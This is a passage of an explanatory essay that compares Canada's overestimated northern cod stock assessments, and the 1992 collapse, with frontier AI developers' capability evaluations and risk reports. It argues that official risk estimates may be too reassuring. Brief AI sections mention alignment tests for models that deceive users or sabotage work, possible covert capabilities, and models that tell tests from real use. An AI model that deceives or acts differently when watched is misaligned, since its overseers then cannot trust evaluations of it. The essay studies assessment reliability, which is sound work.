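# Governing AI when official risk assessments are overconfident, with lessons from the cod fishery

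## The cod fishery, AI safety assessments and the problem they share

Most limits on dangerous activities rest on an official assessment. Somebody estimates how close the danger is, and somebody else uses the estimate to set the limit. If the estimate understates the danger, the limit will be too loose even when everyone follows the rules. This happened with Canada's northern cod. Government scientists overestimated the stock for about a decade, ministers set catch limits too high, and in 1992 the government closed what had once been the largest cod fishery in the world. The companies that build the most capable AI models now assess how dangerous those models are, and they use the assessments to decide what to train and release. It is an open question whether these assessments also understate the danger.

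### Northern cod from 1968 to 1992

Northern cod is the stock of Atlantic cod (*Gadus morhua*) off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. European factory trawlers arrived there in the 1960s, and the catch peaked in 1968 at about 800,000 tonnes, roughly three times the yearly average of the 1950s according to Sustainable Fisheries UW, a University of Washington website. In *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, a history of the stock, Baird, Bishop and Murphy of the Canadian fisheries department report that foreign fleets took about 690,000 tonnes that year and Canadian boats about 120,000. By 1978 the total catch had fallen to about 140,000 tonnes.

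In 1977 Canada extended its fishing zone to 200 nautical miles, cut foreign allocations and set out to rebuild the cod stock. For some years scientists based their advised catches on 80% of the usual target rate. In 1983 they concluded that the mature fish had recovered to within the intended range of 1.2 to 1.8 million tonnes, and they raised their advice to the full target rate. Annual catches were between 230,000 and 266,000 tonnes from 1982 on, and the 1987 assessment pointed to a still higher quota. By early 1989 the scientists had concluded that they had been overestimating the stock, partly because they had inferred too much from the trawlers' catch rates. The target rate now allowed a catch of only 125,000 tonnes, but the government set the 1989 quota at 235,000.

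On 2 July 1992 the Canadian government closed the cod fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich recount in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* that the government expected the closure to last two years. The commercial fishery did not reopen until 2024.

How much fishing contributed to the collapse is still disputed. Hutchings and colleagues, who were critics of the department, treat overfishing as the main cause. The department's latest assessment, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), links the collapse of the region's ecosystems to both extreme cold and overfishing, and its model estimates that deaths from natural causes rose sharply around 1992 to 1994. However this dispute is resolved, the stock was overestimated before natural deaths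 peaked. Baird and colleagues reported that the 1986 stock had been only about 60% of the size given in the 1987 assessment.

### From fish to quota

Nobody can count the cod in the sea, so scientists use a model to estimate how many there are and how fast people are catching them. This estimate is called a stock assessment. The model's inputs are landings, the ages of the landed fish, and an index of abundance, such as the catch of a research vessel that tows the same kind of net every autumn. One of the two most important results is spawning stock biomass, the total weight of mature fish. The department estimated it at 542,000 tonnes for the start of 2026, with a 95% range of 423,000 to 696,000.

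The other is fishing mortality, written F, the rate at which fishing removes fish from the stock. F is an instantaneous rate, applied continuously as the stock shrinks, so it is not the percentage removed in a year. Leaving natural deaths aside, a year of fishing at rate F removes a share of 1 − e^(−F) of the fish that the fleet can catch. An F of 0.20 removes 18%, 0.40 removes 33%, and 1.0, which the fishery came close to in the mid-1970s, removes 63%.

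Canada's target for cod was a fishing rate called F0.1. The name comes from a curve that shows the average weight of catch the fishery gets from each young fish that joins the stock. As F rises from zero, the curve climbs steeply and then flattens, because heavy fishing takes the fish before they have grown. F0.1 is the point where the slope is a tenth of its starting value, so a little more fishing adds only a tenth of the catch it would add in a barely fished stock. For northern cod F0.1 was 0.20, hence the 18%. Applying that rate to the estimated stock gives a catch in tonnes. The government then sets the legal limit for the season, called the total allowable catch or quota, which may differ from the scientists' figure.

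Until 1972 a politically independent body, the Fisheries Research Board of Canada, ran most of the research. From 1979 the scientists worked inside the new Department of Fisheries and Oceans, which also managed the fishery. Hutchings and colleagues describe how the scientists' analyses reached the Minister in the 1980s. Department scientists presented them to a committee of other department scientists, the Canadian Atlantic Fisheries Scientific Advisory Committee. A subcommittee wrote a report, which the public could not see, and a steering committee vetted it and drew up the advice. The advice went to the Atlantic Groundfish Advisory Committee, where the fishing industry sat with federal and provincial officials. This committee made a recommendation to the department's senior managers, and the Minister decided.

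For the 1991 cod quota, scientists listed three options: 100,000 tonnes, the catch at the target fishing rate (F0.1); 150,000 tonnes, halfway between that and the current quota; and 170,000 tonnes, the catch at twice the target rate. They also advised that there was no need to come down to the target rate that year. The industry and government committee therefore left out the lowest figure and debated 150,000, 170,000 and 200,000 tonnes, with little information on the risk of each. The Minister set the quota at 190,000 tonnes, and the fishery was closed in 1992.

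The process is more open today. University scientists, Indigenous governments, the fishing industry and environmental groups took part in the review meeting of March 2026, and the assessment gives probabilities for each possible catch. If boats take about 64,000 tonnes a year, for example, the department puts the chance of a smaller spawning stock in 2029 at 44%. The process still ends with the Minister announcing the limit, as happened in June 2026 (Government of Canada, *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent*, 2026). Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach* gives the new limit as 59,000 tonnes.

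### How an AI developer judges danger

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose models. They cannot tell what a model can do by reading its code, so they have to test it. These tests are called capability evaluations, and the ones discussed here measure abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-protected computers. The score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance through prompts, tools, time and further training. If they put in too little, a strong model looks weak. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the model-testing organisation METR, lists full elicitation among the intentions that developers' policies share.

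Developers also test what a model tends to do, not just what it is able to do. In these alignment tests they check, for instance, whether a model that has the chance will deceive its users or sabotage the work they give it.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which test results trigger which precautions. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such commitments are voluntary, although the frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

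Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds, as such frameworks typically do. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. For these models, the company applies filters that block dangerous answers, restricts who can bypass the filters, and secures the model against theft. A higher threshold covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. The policy has become less binding since its first version in 2023, which, as GovAI recount, committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate precautions in place. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

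The closest equivalent to a stock assessment is the risk report, a developer's published argument about how much danger its models pose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a chapter on misaligned models, whose aims differ from those their developer intended. The chapter's argument has eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. The first limitation it then lists is that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. OpenAI calls a structured, evidence-based argument of this type a safety case. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).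 It described full safety cases as an aspiration.

All this evidence bears on whether to continue training a model, whether to let the company's own staff use it, and whether to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate protections for each of these stages. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. This is close to the Canadian arrangement, except that all three bodies belong to one company.

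Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September 2026 with the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, places them above the lower weapons threshold and below the higher one, a judgement the company held "with some uncertainty". The company also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", after incidents in cybersecurity tests. It then released Fable, which has the stronger safeguards, to everyone, and Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions, to vetted users. On the same day, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. Developers do sometimes reach conclusions that are inconvenient for them, and anyone who claims that their assessments lean towards reassurance has to allow for that.

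### Two ways to be overconfident

An assessment can be overconfident because its central estimate understates the risk or because its stated range of error is too narrow. These two errors cause different kinds of harm, though people often confuse them.

If the central estimate of the stock is too high, the fleet can overfish without exceeding its quota. Suppose scientists estimate the harvestable stock at 1,000,000 tonnes and the government allows the target share of 18%, or 180,000 tonnes. If the true stock is 600,000 tonnes, an error proportionally about as large as the one in the 1987 assessment, the fleet's legal catch is 30% of the fish. That is a fishing mortality (F) of about 0.36 instead of the intended 0.20. If the same error recurs every year, so does the overfishing. Something like this happened in the cod fishery, where the scientific committee's own 1986 review showed, as Hutchings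 and colleagues read it, that fishing mortality had been about double the target since 1977.

Suppose that the central estimate of 1,000,000 tonnes is right on average, and that the scientists give it a 95% range of plus or minus 100,000. Their errors are actually three times as wide, so the correct range is plus or minus 300,000. Suppose also that serious harm to the stock begins below 800,000 tonnes. If the errors follow a normal curve, the chance that the stock is already below that level is about one in 20,000 using the stated range, but about one in ten using the correct range. A minister who read only the stated range would see no reason to leave a margin. For northern cod, the range was often missing altogether. Hutchings and colleagues complain that assessment documents often gave a single view of a stock's health, with little or no indication of how far off it might be.

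Fisheries scientists overestimated the cod stock, which made the danger to the fishery look smaller than it was. In an AI capability evaluation, underestimating the model's ability has the same effect. Suppose testers find that a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks, but it would have completed 40% with better prompts and more time. If the developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards at 30%, the developer will not add them.

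Ranges that are too narrow are harder to detect in AI safety assessments, because developers state many of their conclusions in words rather than numbers. If a company calls an outcome "very unlikely", a reader cannot tell whether the company means one chance in twenty or one in two thousand, and a single bad event would not prove the claim wrong either way.

### A hypothesis to test

In both the cod fishery and the AI industry, somebody has to keep an activity within limits that depend on a hidden state (the number of fish, or the abilities and tendencies of a model). The people who estimate that state have a stake in the answer, though the stakes differ. A government biologist's salary did not rise with the catch, but the biologist worked for the department that managed the fishery, and the industry had seats on the committee that received the advice. An AI developer assesses a product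 that it wants to sell. These stakes can skew even honest estimates, because the evidence leaves room for judgement. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

This shared structure does not prove that AI assessments err in the same way, though. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could make the AI problem worse than the fishery's, since cod do not behave differently when a survey vessel is overhead. On the other hand, cod scientists were estimating one stock year after year with much the same data and methods, so a mistake could persist in a way that it might not when each new model gets fresh tests. The comparison is therefore a hypothesis that evidence can contradict. If AI assessments err as the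 cod assessments did, later evidence should show that they were too reassuring more often than too alarming. If the errors fall evenly on both sides, or if developers have mostly overstated the danger, the cod record is a poor guide to AI, and correcting for optimism would make the assessments worse.

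## How the cod stock came to be overestimated

Canada's scientists estimated the number of cod mainly from the catch rates of commercial trawlers and the catches of research surveys. The two often conflicted, and the scientists had no good rule for choosing between them. Some of their errors came from trusting the trawler data too much, but one of the worst came from a survey.

### Working backwards from the catch

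The scientists used sequential population analysis, which estimates how many fish were alive in past years from how many later died. For example, if they knew how many cod born in 1970 the fleet caught at each age from four until hardly any were left, they could add up those catches to get a minimum for how many had been alive in each earlier year. They then added an allowance for natural deaths. In *Assessment of the cod stock in NAFO Divisions 2J and 3KL*, Baird and Bishop (1989) assumed a natural mortality rate of 0.20 in every year.

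This works well for the distant past and badly for the present, because the fleet has not yet caught most of the fish that are alive now. For the latest year the scientists have to supply a value for fishing mortality (F) and work out the stock from it. If M is natural mortality, the share of the available fish that the fleet takes in a year is

F / (F + M) × (1 − e^(−(F + M)))

For a given catch, underestimating F leads to overestimating the stock. With M at 0.20, the fleet took about 16% of the fish if F was 0.20 and about 30% if F was 0.40. (The 16% is a little below the 18% given earlier because some fish now die naturally before a trawler reaches them.) A catch of 250,000 tonnes therefore implies a stock of about 1.5 million tonnes if F was 0.20, but about 830,000 tonnes if F was 0.40.

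To choose F, the scientists tried several values and looked for the one whose reconstructed history best matched an outside index of abundance. Baird and colleagues, two of whom wrote the assessments of 1987 and 1989, describe three tests of a good match: a high correlation, an acceptable pattern in the most recent errors, and a fitted line that passed close to the origin. In almost every assessment, each test gave a different F, so the scientists had to use their judgement. They sometimes applied the tests differently from one year to the next.

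### Why trawler catch rates mislead

A simple formula relates the catch rate to the stock:

catch rate = q × B^β

B is the biomass of fish, and q, the catchability, measures how good the fleet is at catching them. The exponent β determines how strongly the catch rate responds to a change in the stock. The assessors assumed that β was 1, so halving the stock would halve the catch rate.

But trawlers seek out concentrations of fish. The offshore fleet worked mainly in winter, on the dense concentrations that cod form before and during spawning. A shrinking stock can still form dense concentrations, and the catch rate then falls more slowly than the stock, so β is below 1. If β is 0.5, halving the stock multiplies the catch rate by the square root of one half, or 0.71, a fall of only 29%. An assessor who assumes that β is 1 will think that 71% of the fish remain when only 50% do, an overestimate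 of 41%.

Fleets also get better at fishing, which raises q. With β at 0.5, a 41% rise in q completely hides a halving of the stock. An improvement of 3.5% a year produces that rise in ten years.

Catch rates off Newfoundland more than tripled between 1978 and 1985. Baird and colleagues later concluded that part of this rise came from changes in the fleet's efficiency. From 1980 the scientists had used a statistical model to adjust the catch rates for country, gear, season and area. Such an adjustment can account for a shift from one type of trawler to another, but if all the trawlers improve together, the higher catch rates look like a sign of more fish.

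Canadian trawlers replaced foreign fleets after 1977, which caused a separate problem. *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance* (Murphy and Shelton, 1997) traces it through the old assessments. For a given increase in the stock, the catch rate rose more steeply in the new fishery than in the old one, so no single value of q could fit both. In September 1982 the scientists split the catch-rate record in two, but then rescaled the parts to meet in 1979, which brought the problem back. They dropped the older data in 1985, and their estimate of the stock fell sharply.

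### Taking the midpoint

Canadian research vessels had surveyed the northern part of the stock each autumn since the late 1970s. Such a survey samples randomly chosen places instead of following the fish, so improvements in commercial fishing do not affect its results. But it makes few tows, so a single year's result can be far too high or too low.

According to Baird and colleagues, the surveys always gave a lower estimate of the stock than the catch rates did. The assessors had no justification for giving either one more weight, and they usually settled on a figure midway between the two. Murphy and Shelton correct parts of this account. By their reading, the assessors averaged only in 1984, 1986, 1987 and 1989, and in 1986 the two indicators happened to give similar answers. The assessors had used catch rates alone in 1983, and their estimate of the stock fell when they began averaging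 the following year, so the midpoint was at least an improvement.

Averaging two instruments makes sense if each is as likely to overestimate the stock as to underestimate it. If one tends to overestimate it, the average keeps half of that bias every year. A persistent gap between the two also suggests that at least one has a systematic fault. Once the assessors had a midpoint, readers of the advice had little reason to ask which instrument was at fault.

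### The 1987 assessment

In the spring of 1987 the assessors thought the stock was thriving. *Assessment of the cod stock in NAFO divisions 2J+3KL* (Baird and Bishop, 1987) estimated that the biomass of cod aged four and over had grown from about 280,000 tonnes in 1976 to about 1.5 million tonnes in 1986. Cod born in just three years, 1980 to 1982, made up about 80% of that biomass. The assessment put fishing mortality at 0.21, almost exactly the target of 0.20.

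The trawlers' catch rates had been rising since 1978. They fell slightly in 1986, but they had also fallen in 1982 and then recovered, so the assessors did not take the drop as a sign of fewer fish.

The autumn survey of 1986 found far more cod than those of 1984 and 1985. A stock cannot grow that fast in a year, so at least one of the surveys had to be wrong. The assessors suspected the two low ones. The water near the seabed in those years was the coldest since the surveys began, and they thought the cold might have put some of the cod out of the net's reach. The two surveys had also found fewer of some flatfish that boats hardly fished for, which again suggested that the net was missing fish. These doubts made the high 1986 figure easier to believe, and it had a large influence on the final estimate.

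Baird and colleagues recount this reasoning without defending the result. The reasoning was reasonable in part, since a better model fitted two years later showed that the 1984 and 1985 surveys were too low. But the 1986 survey was much too high, and in 1987 the assessors had looked harder for faults in the discouraging surveys than in the encouraging one. The high figure also brought the survey closer to the catch rates than it had been in earlier assessments. Both indicators were now too high, but their closer agreement seemed to settle an old disagreement in favour of more fish.

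The index had only nine years of data, so one bad point could change the whole assessment. The assessors could have checked for this by simply repeating the calculation without the 1986 survey. When they did this in 1989, the estimate of fishing mortality came out 14% higher.

The assessors used the estimate of 1.5 million tonnes to calculate how much the fleet could catch in 1988 at the target rate (F0.1), but published accounts differ on the result. The history by Baird and colleagues gives 266,000 tonnes in its abstract and about 290,000 in its text, while the original assessment by Baird and Bishop gives 293,000. The 266,000 figure matches the quota the government set for 1988. That quota was therefore lower than the scientists' figures allowed, but still much too high. The biomass was later corrected to about 60% of the 1987 estimate, which puts it at roughly 900,000 tonnes for 1986.

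### The revision of 1988 and 1989

The estimate began to look wrong in the autumn of 1988. Catch rates had dipped again in 1987, and the scientists had started to doubt the 1986 survey. They also had a new calibration tool, ADAPT, which left less to their judgement because it estimated the stock by minimising the squared gaps between the index and the model's predictions. They waited a few months for the rest of the 1988 data, which confirmed that they had been overestimating the stock.

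The early 1989 assessment by Baird and Bishop shows how far apart the two indicators still were. The model gave a fishing mortality of about 0.57 for 1988 when calibrated to the surveys and about 0.30 when calibrated to the catch rates. By the formula above, the same catch implies about 70% more fish at the lower mortality. In the survey version, the number of cod had been falling since 1985 and was at its lowest since 1980, while in the catch-rate version it had grown fairly steadily for a decade.

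Although the new model had made each estimate more objective, Baird and Bishop still averaged the two and got 0.436. If they had used the surveys alone, their estimate of the fish large enough to be fully exposed to fishing would have been about a fifth lower.

Even at the midpoint, fishing mortality had been about 0.45 since 1982, more than twice the target. The catch at the target rate was 125,000 tonnes, down from the 293,000 tonnes calculated in 1987.

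The government's quota of 235,000 tonnes was, according to Baird and colleagues, the catch that would keep the stock about the same size from the start of 1989 to the start of 1990. It meant a fishing mortality of roughly 0.4, double the target. The government had in effect settled for holding the stock steady that year instead of rebuilding it, and even this would work only if the new estimate was right. Boats then reported catching about 250,000 tonnes.

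The assessments of 1991 and 1992 were again too high. Murphy and Shelton trace this mainly to the cod born in 1986 and 1987, which looked plentiful in the surveys when they were young and then vanished at ages five and six. Catch rates made the overestimate worse, because from 1989 trawlers kept up good catches on dense concentrations in a small area while the stock as a whole declined.

### How much the catch rates explain

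The usual lesson of the cod collapse is that scientists should not rely on commercial catch rates. Fisheries scientists concluded in the 1990s that using these rates as an index of abundance carries a major risk of overestimating the stock, so governments should keep paying for surveys whatever model they use. They also concluded that optimistic long-term forecasts can do damage even before anyone sets a quota too high, because such forecasts encourage the industry to build more fishing capacity than the stock can support. And although cod lay many eggs, the scientists found that heavy fishing can still leave too few adults to replenish the stock, so target fishing rates should be lower than had been usual, especially where the estimates are uncertain.

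In 1994 the biologists Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers made the strongest case against using catch rates to estimate the stock. They argued that the catch rate varied with roughly the 0.4 to 0.5 power of the stock (β in the formula above), and that the trawlers' growing efficiency had contributed to serious overestimates.

Murphy and Shelton, who worked for the department, rejected much of this. They objected that for the later 1980s Hutchings and Myers had used raw catch rates from one class of trawler, while the assessments used adjusted ones. When they compared the adjusted rates, age by age, with later estimates of the stock, a straight line fitted about as well as a curve. The catch rates had followed the stock reasonably well until about 1988, then stayed high as the fish declined. Murphy and Shelton also found no strong argument for discarding the 1978 to 1982 data, although Murphy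 had co-written the 1991 history that defended doing so. They blamed the 1987 error mostly on the 1986 survey, since the catch rates had hardly changed between 1985 and 1986.

Murphy and Shelton also questioned the common belief that inshore fishermen had seen the decline coming. Inshore catches did fall in the early and middle 1980s, and some people took this as proof that the stock was shrinking. Murphy and Shelton attributed the fall to the small numbers of cod born in 1976 and 1977. By their figures, the stock as a whole grew by about 60% between 1980 and 1985, and inshore catches in several areas rose again once the larger generations born from 1980 reached the nets.

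In *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?* (2005), Shelton re-estimated the historical stock from survey data alone and compared the result with estimates that also used catch rates. The catch rates had added to the overestimate in some years, but he found no evidence that the assumed relationship between catch rate and stock size had been a significant factor in the collapse.

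Murphy and Shelton were defending their own department, and they particularly resented what they saw as a veiled accusation that its scientists had distorted the data to suit government policy. Still, their year-by-year account fits the record better than the claim that trawler data misled everyone for a decade. Catch rates skewed the assessments most at the start of the 1980s, when the scientists mixed two fleets, and at the end of the decade, when the fish were bunched together. In between, the error came from a survey. A β below 1 is a hazard in any fishery, but the evidence that it drove this error is weak. Dropping catch rates would have improved some assessments but would not have prevented the mistake of 1987.

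### Overfishing or natural deaths

Whether the overestimates caused the collapse is a separate question. They did a great deal of harm if fishing destroyed the stock, but if most of the cod died of something else, a perfect assessment might have saved fewer of them than people suppose.

Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997) tested the overfishing explanation in *Why do fish stocks collapse?* by checking whether too few young fish had been arriving to replace the old in six Canadian cod stocks that had collapsed by 1993. They found no such shortage, and they calculated that they would almost certainly have detected an overall drop of 20%. In all six stocks, young cod died faster when fishing mortality on the adults was high, as one would expect if crews were throwing small fish overboard dead without recording them. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) also reports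 very high fishing mortality in the years before the collapses and concludes that it caused the declines.

The government at first blamed the environment for the collapse, above all cold water. Hutchings (2022), in *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries*, calls the evidence for this weak. The sea surface off St. John's was unusually cold in 1991 compared with the years since the mid-1940s, but the water between 50 and 175 metres was not. The cod had also come through colder and longer spells between the mid-19th and early 20th centuries without an apparent collapse. He argues that the difference in 1991 was that the stock was much smaller, and small populations are more vulnerable to such shocks.

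The department's present model attributes a much larger share of cod deaths to natural causes. Regular, Skanes and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Assessment of the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J3KL* that natural mortality rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. At a rate of 2.5, 92% of the fish die within a year even without fishing. The 1989 assessment had assumed a rate of 0.20, at which 18% die.

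This estimate depends heavily on tags. For decades scientists have tagged cod and asked fishermen to return the tags from any they catch. If boats had taken the cod that disappeared in the early 1990s, more tags should have come back. To fit the tag returns, the model must count most of the missing fish as natural deaths. A lack of food is a plausible cause of these deaths. Capelin, a small fish and one of the cod's main prey, collapsed in 1991, and an index of starvation among older cod rose about fivefold in the early 1990s.

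Regular and colleagues acknowledge that their result conflicts with several studies that blame fishing, some by Hutchings and Myers. They also concede that unreported catches could account for part of the peak, particularly if the crews who caught the fish did not report the tags. The model allows for some unreported catch, with a total catch of up to 1.5 times the official figure for 1978 to 1991 and up to twice the official figure for 1992 to 2005. It could count any catch beyond those limits as natural deaths. Tag returns have also become harder to interpret. Fisheries and Oceans Canada left the tag data from 2020 onwards out of its 2026 assessment because returns had not risen with the catch and nobody had established why. This does not undermine the tag data from the early 1990s, but it is a reason not to treat the peak of 2.5 as a measurement.

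Both sides can accept that the fleet was fishing too hard in the 1980s. In the department's own model, fishing killed more cod than natural causes did during most of the period from the 1950s to the 1980s. The two sides disagree about what happened after about 1990, and therefore about how much a better assessment could have achieved.

If Hutchings and Myers are right, both the error and the collapse were largely avoidable. The scientists already had surveys that pointed to a smaller stock, and quotas based on those surveys would have left more fish in the sea. In *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada*, Schijns, Froese and colleagues attribute the crash to industrial trawling under a management system that only seemed sophisticated. They estimate, according to Hakai Magazine's *Want to Save a Failing Fishery?*, that careful management after the foreign fleets left could have led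 to a lasting catch of about 200,000 tonnes a year. Actual catches from 1982 on were only 15% to 33% above that, although the stock would first have needed a few years of strict limits to grow back.

If the department's model is right, better use of the surveys in 1987 would have left a larger stock in 1991, but most of those fish might have died anyway. The more serious mistake in that case was to hold natural mortality constant at 0.20, because a model with that assumption could not have shown cod starving in large numbers, however the assessors weighted surveys against catch rates. It is also unclear whether anyone in 1987 could have foreseen the loss of the capelin. Lower catches in the 1980s would still have given the stock some protection if Hutchings is right that a small stock is less able to survive a bad year.

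## Checking past assessments for errors in one direction

Any estimate of a hidden quantity will be somewhat wrong, so one bad assessment is weak evidence against the method. A run of errors in the same direction is much stronger evidence. When later assessments keep revising earlier ones in the same direction, fisheries scientists call the pattern retrospective bias. They can check for it without knowing how many fish there are, because they only need to compare old and newer estimates for the same years.

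### The retrospective test

Suppose a model has data up to 2025. The scientists first run it on all the data. Then they remove the 2025 data, run it again, and record its estimate for 2024, now the last year. They remove the 2024 data as well and record the estimate for 2023, and so on for at least five years. Each recorded estimate is roughly what the model would have given at the time. The scientists then compare each one with the full-data estimate for the same year.

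In 1999 the Canadian fisheries scientist Robert Mohn proposed a single number to summarise the gaps. In the averaged form that most assessments now use, Mohn's rho is

ρ = (1/n) × Σ (E − L) / L

E is the early estimate for a year, L is the full-data estimate for that year, and n is the number of years compared. If rho for biomass is positive, the model has tended to overestimate the stock. For fishing mortality, the reassuring error is a negative rho, which means the model has tended to underestimate it.

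The numbers in this example are invented, in thousands of tonnes:

| Last year of data | Estimate for that year | Full-data estimate for the same year | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 140 | 100 | +0.40 |
| 2021 | 130 | 100 | +0.30 |
| 2022 | 100 | 80 | +0.25 |
| 2023 | 96 | 80 | +0.20 |
| 2024 | 77 | 70 | +0.10 |

The gaps add up to 1.25, and dividing by five gives a rho of 0.25, which means the model overestimated the latest year by 25% on average. The gap for 2024 is the smallest partly because the full run has only one more year of data than the run it is compared with, so that gap may well grow as more years of data are added.

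Some gap will appear by chance even if the model is sound. Vázquez and Mandado (2010), in *Random Retrospective Pattern in Fish Stock Assessment*, simulated how several such indices respond to random errors in catch and survey data. In *Looking in the rear-view mirror* (2014), Felipe Hurtado-Ferro, Athol Whitten and colleagues proposed warning levels. For long-lived fish, a rho for spawning biomass above 0.20 or below −0.15 is a concern. For short-lived fish such as sardines, whose numbers swing more, the levels are 0.30 and −0.22. These bounds contained 90% of the results in simulations with a correctly specified model, so about one sound model in ten will produce a false alarm. By these levels, the invented stock above would be a concern if it were a long-lived flatfish but not if it were a sardine.

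Five overestimates out of five could still be luck, because each run shares nearly all its data with the next and one unusual survey can push several of them the same way. If the five runs were independent, the chance of all of them erring in the same direction would be only one in sixteen.

A high rho is a reason to distrust a model, but a low rho does not prove that the model is accurate. In the same simulations, rho did not track the size or even the direction of the model's true error. Both figures in each comparison come from the same model. If that model uses the wrong natural death rate in every year, all its runs can be wrong by a similar proportion and still match each other.

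### Comparing assessments as published

The retrospective test uses today's model and today's corrected data. An investigator can also compare the figures that scientists gave the minister at the time with the latest figures for the same years. The gaps then reflect all the errors in the data, the choice of model, and the assessors' judgement. By this measure, the 1987 estimate of northern cod was about 67% too high.

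The two comparisons can disagree. Assessors who find a large rho often change the model until rho shrinks, and the new model then passes the test although the published record is as bad as before. The first comparison holds the method constant, so it is the one needed to repair a model. Anyone deciding how far to trust an institution's next report needs the second, which is also the only one available when nobody can rerun the old method. The second comparison is also possible for AI models wherever somebody retests an old model with better methods.

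### What to do about a bias

The best remedy for a retrospective pattern is to find its cause, which is usually a change in something the model holds constant. Suppose a survey vessel gets a better net and catches 20% more of the cod in its path. If the model isn't adjusted for the new net, the higher catches will raise its estimate of the stock. Years later, when the fleet has caught most of the cod born in those years, the total catch is too small to match that estimate, and the next assessment revises it down. Unrecorded catches or a rise in natural deaths can produce a similar pattern, so the pattern alone is not enough to identify the cause.

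If scientists can't find the cause of the bias, they can divide the latest estimate by 1 + ρ. If the model in the invented example estimates the 2025 stock at 75,000 tonnes, the corrected figure is 75,000 / 1.25, or 60,000 tonnes. A catch limit of 18% of the stock would then drop from 13,500 to 10,800 tonnes. The correction assumes that the next error will be close to the average of the last five, which is reasonable only while the cause of the bias stays about the same.

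Correcting the assessment did not work for yellowtail flounder on Georges Bank, a fishing ground shared by the United States and Canada. The joint assessment had a severe retrospective pattern, and scientists repeatedly revised their estimates of the stock downwards. In 2005 they split the survey records in the mid-1990s and treated the two halves as different instruments. This removed the pattern, but it implied that the surveys had suddenly become much better at catching flounder, and nobody could say why. Within a few years the pattern was back. The scientists then tried correcting by rho, but the stock still failed to grow as the corrected forecasts predicted. In 2014 they abandoned the model and began basing their advice directly on the average catch of three research surveys. This simpler method cannot reconstruct the stock's history or forecast it in any detail, but it has far fewer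 assumptions that can go wrong unnoticed.

### A pattern across 230 stocks

One stock's record is short and noisy, but pooling many stocks can reveal a bias too small to notice in any of them. *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (Edgar, Bates and colleagues, 2024) is the largest attempt so far, covering 986 published assessments of 230 stocks, including most of the world's largest fisheries. It compares each of the 756 older assessments with the newest one for the same stock. The comparison uses the older assessment's estimate for its own final year, which managers would have acted on, and the newest assessment's figure for that year.

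The study's main measure was depletion, meaning spawning biomass as a share of the highest level in the stock's record. A stock counted as overfished below 0.4 and collapsed below 0.1. The older assessments had overstated this share by 11.5% on average, with a standard error of 2.3 points. They had overestimated it for two thirds of the stocks and underestimated it for one third. In any single stock, an error of 11.5% would be too small to reach the warning levels for rho.

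Some errors were much larger than the average. About 17% of the older estimates were more than one and a half times the newest figure, and 8.5% were more than double. The stated ranges of error were also too narrow, so Edgar and colleagues found both kinds of overconfidence. Estimates of Pacific cod in the Gulf of Alaska for the same year differed by a factor of 1.49 from one assessment to the next, far more than the models' uncertainty intervals allowed. The average factor for all 230 stocks was 1.40.

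The bias also depended on the state of the stock. With 14 years of hindsight, their statistical model puts the old estimates for collapsed stocks at about twice the newest figure. For stocks near their historical maximum, the old estimates were about 19% too low. Assessments were therefore dangerously high for the stocks that most needed protection, while cautious estimates for healthy stocks meant fishermen lost some of the catch they could safely have taken.

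Most of the error was in the final year of each assessment, which produces what Edgar and colleagues call phantom recoveries. For example, a depleted stock might stay at 100,000 tonnes for a decade. If an assessment gets the earlier years right but puts the last one at 120,000, its chart ends with an upturn. The next assessment corrects that year to 100,000 but overestimates its own final year, so its chart ends with an upturn too. A manager who sees only the latest chart will think each time that the stock has just started to recover, and may allow more fishing.

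If today's assessments are as biased as the old ones, 24 of the 230 stocks have collapsed rather than the 13 now recognised. The number of stocks below 0.2, a level at which too few young fish may be joining the stock, rises from 41 to 53, an increase of 29%. Froese and Pauly (2024), in *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, misreport this increase as 29% of all the stocks that the UN classes as fished at the maximum sustainable level.

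Nobody has established the cause. Froese and Pauly mainly blame the standard models for assuming that a depleted stock is more productive than it really is. Edgar and colleagues point out that the errors tend to make both shrinking and growing stocks look steadier than they were. They suspect technical faults or confirmation bias, since a modern assessment can have more than 40 adjustable settings and analysts may stop adjusting them when the answer looks familiar. They did not compare different types of model, so we cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

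### Whether the pattern is real

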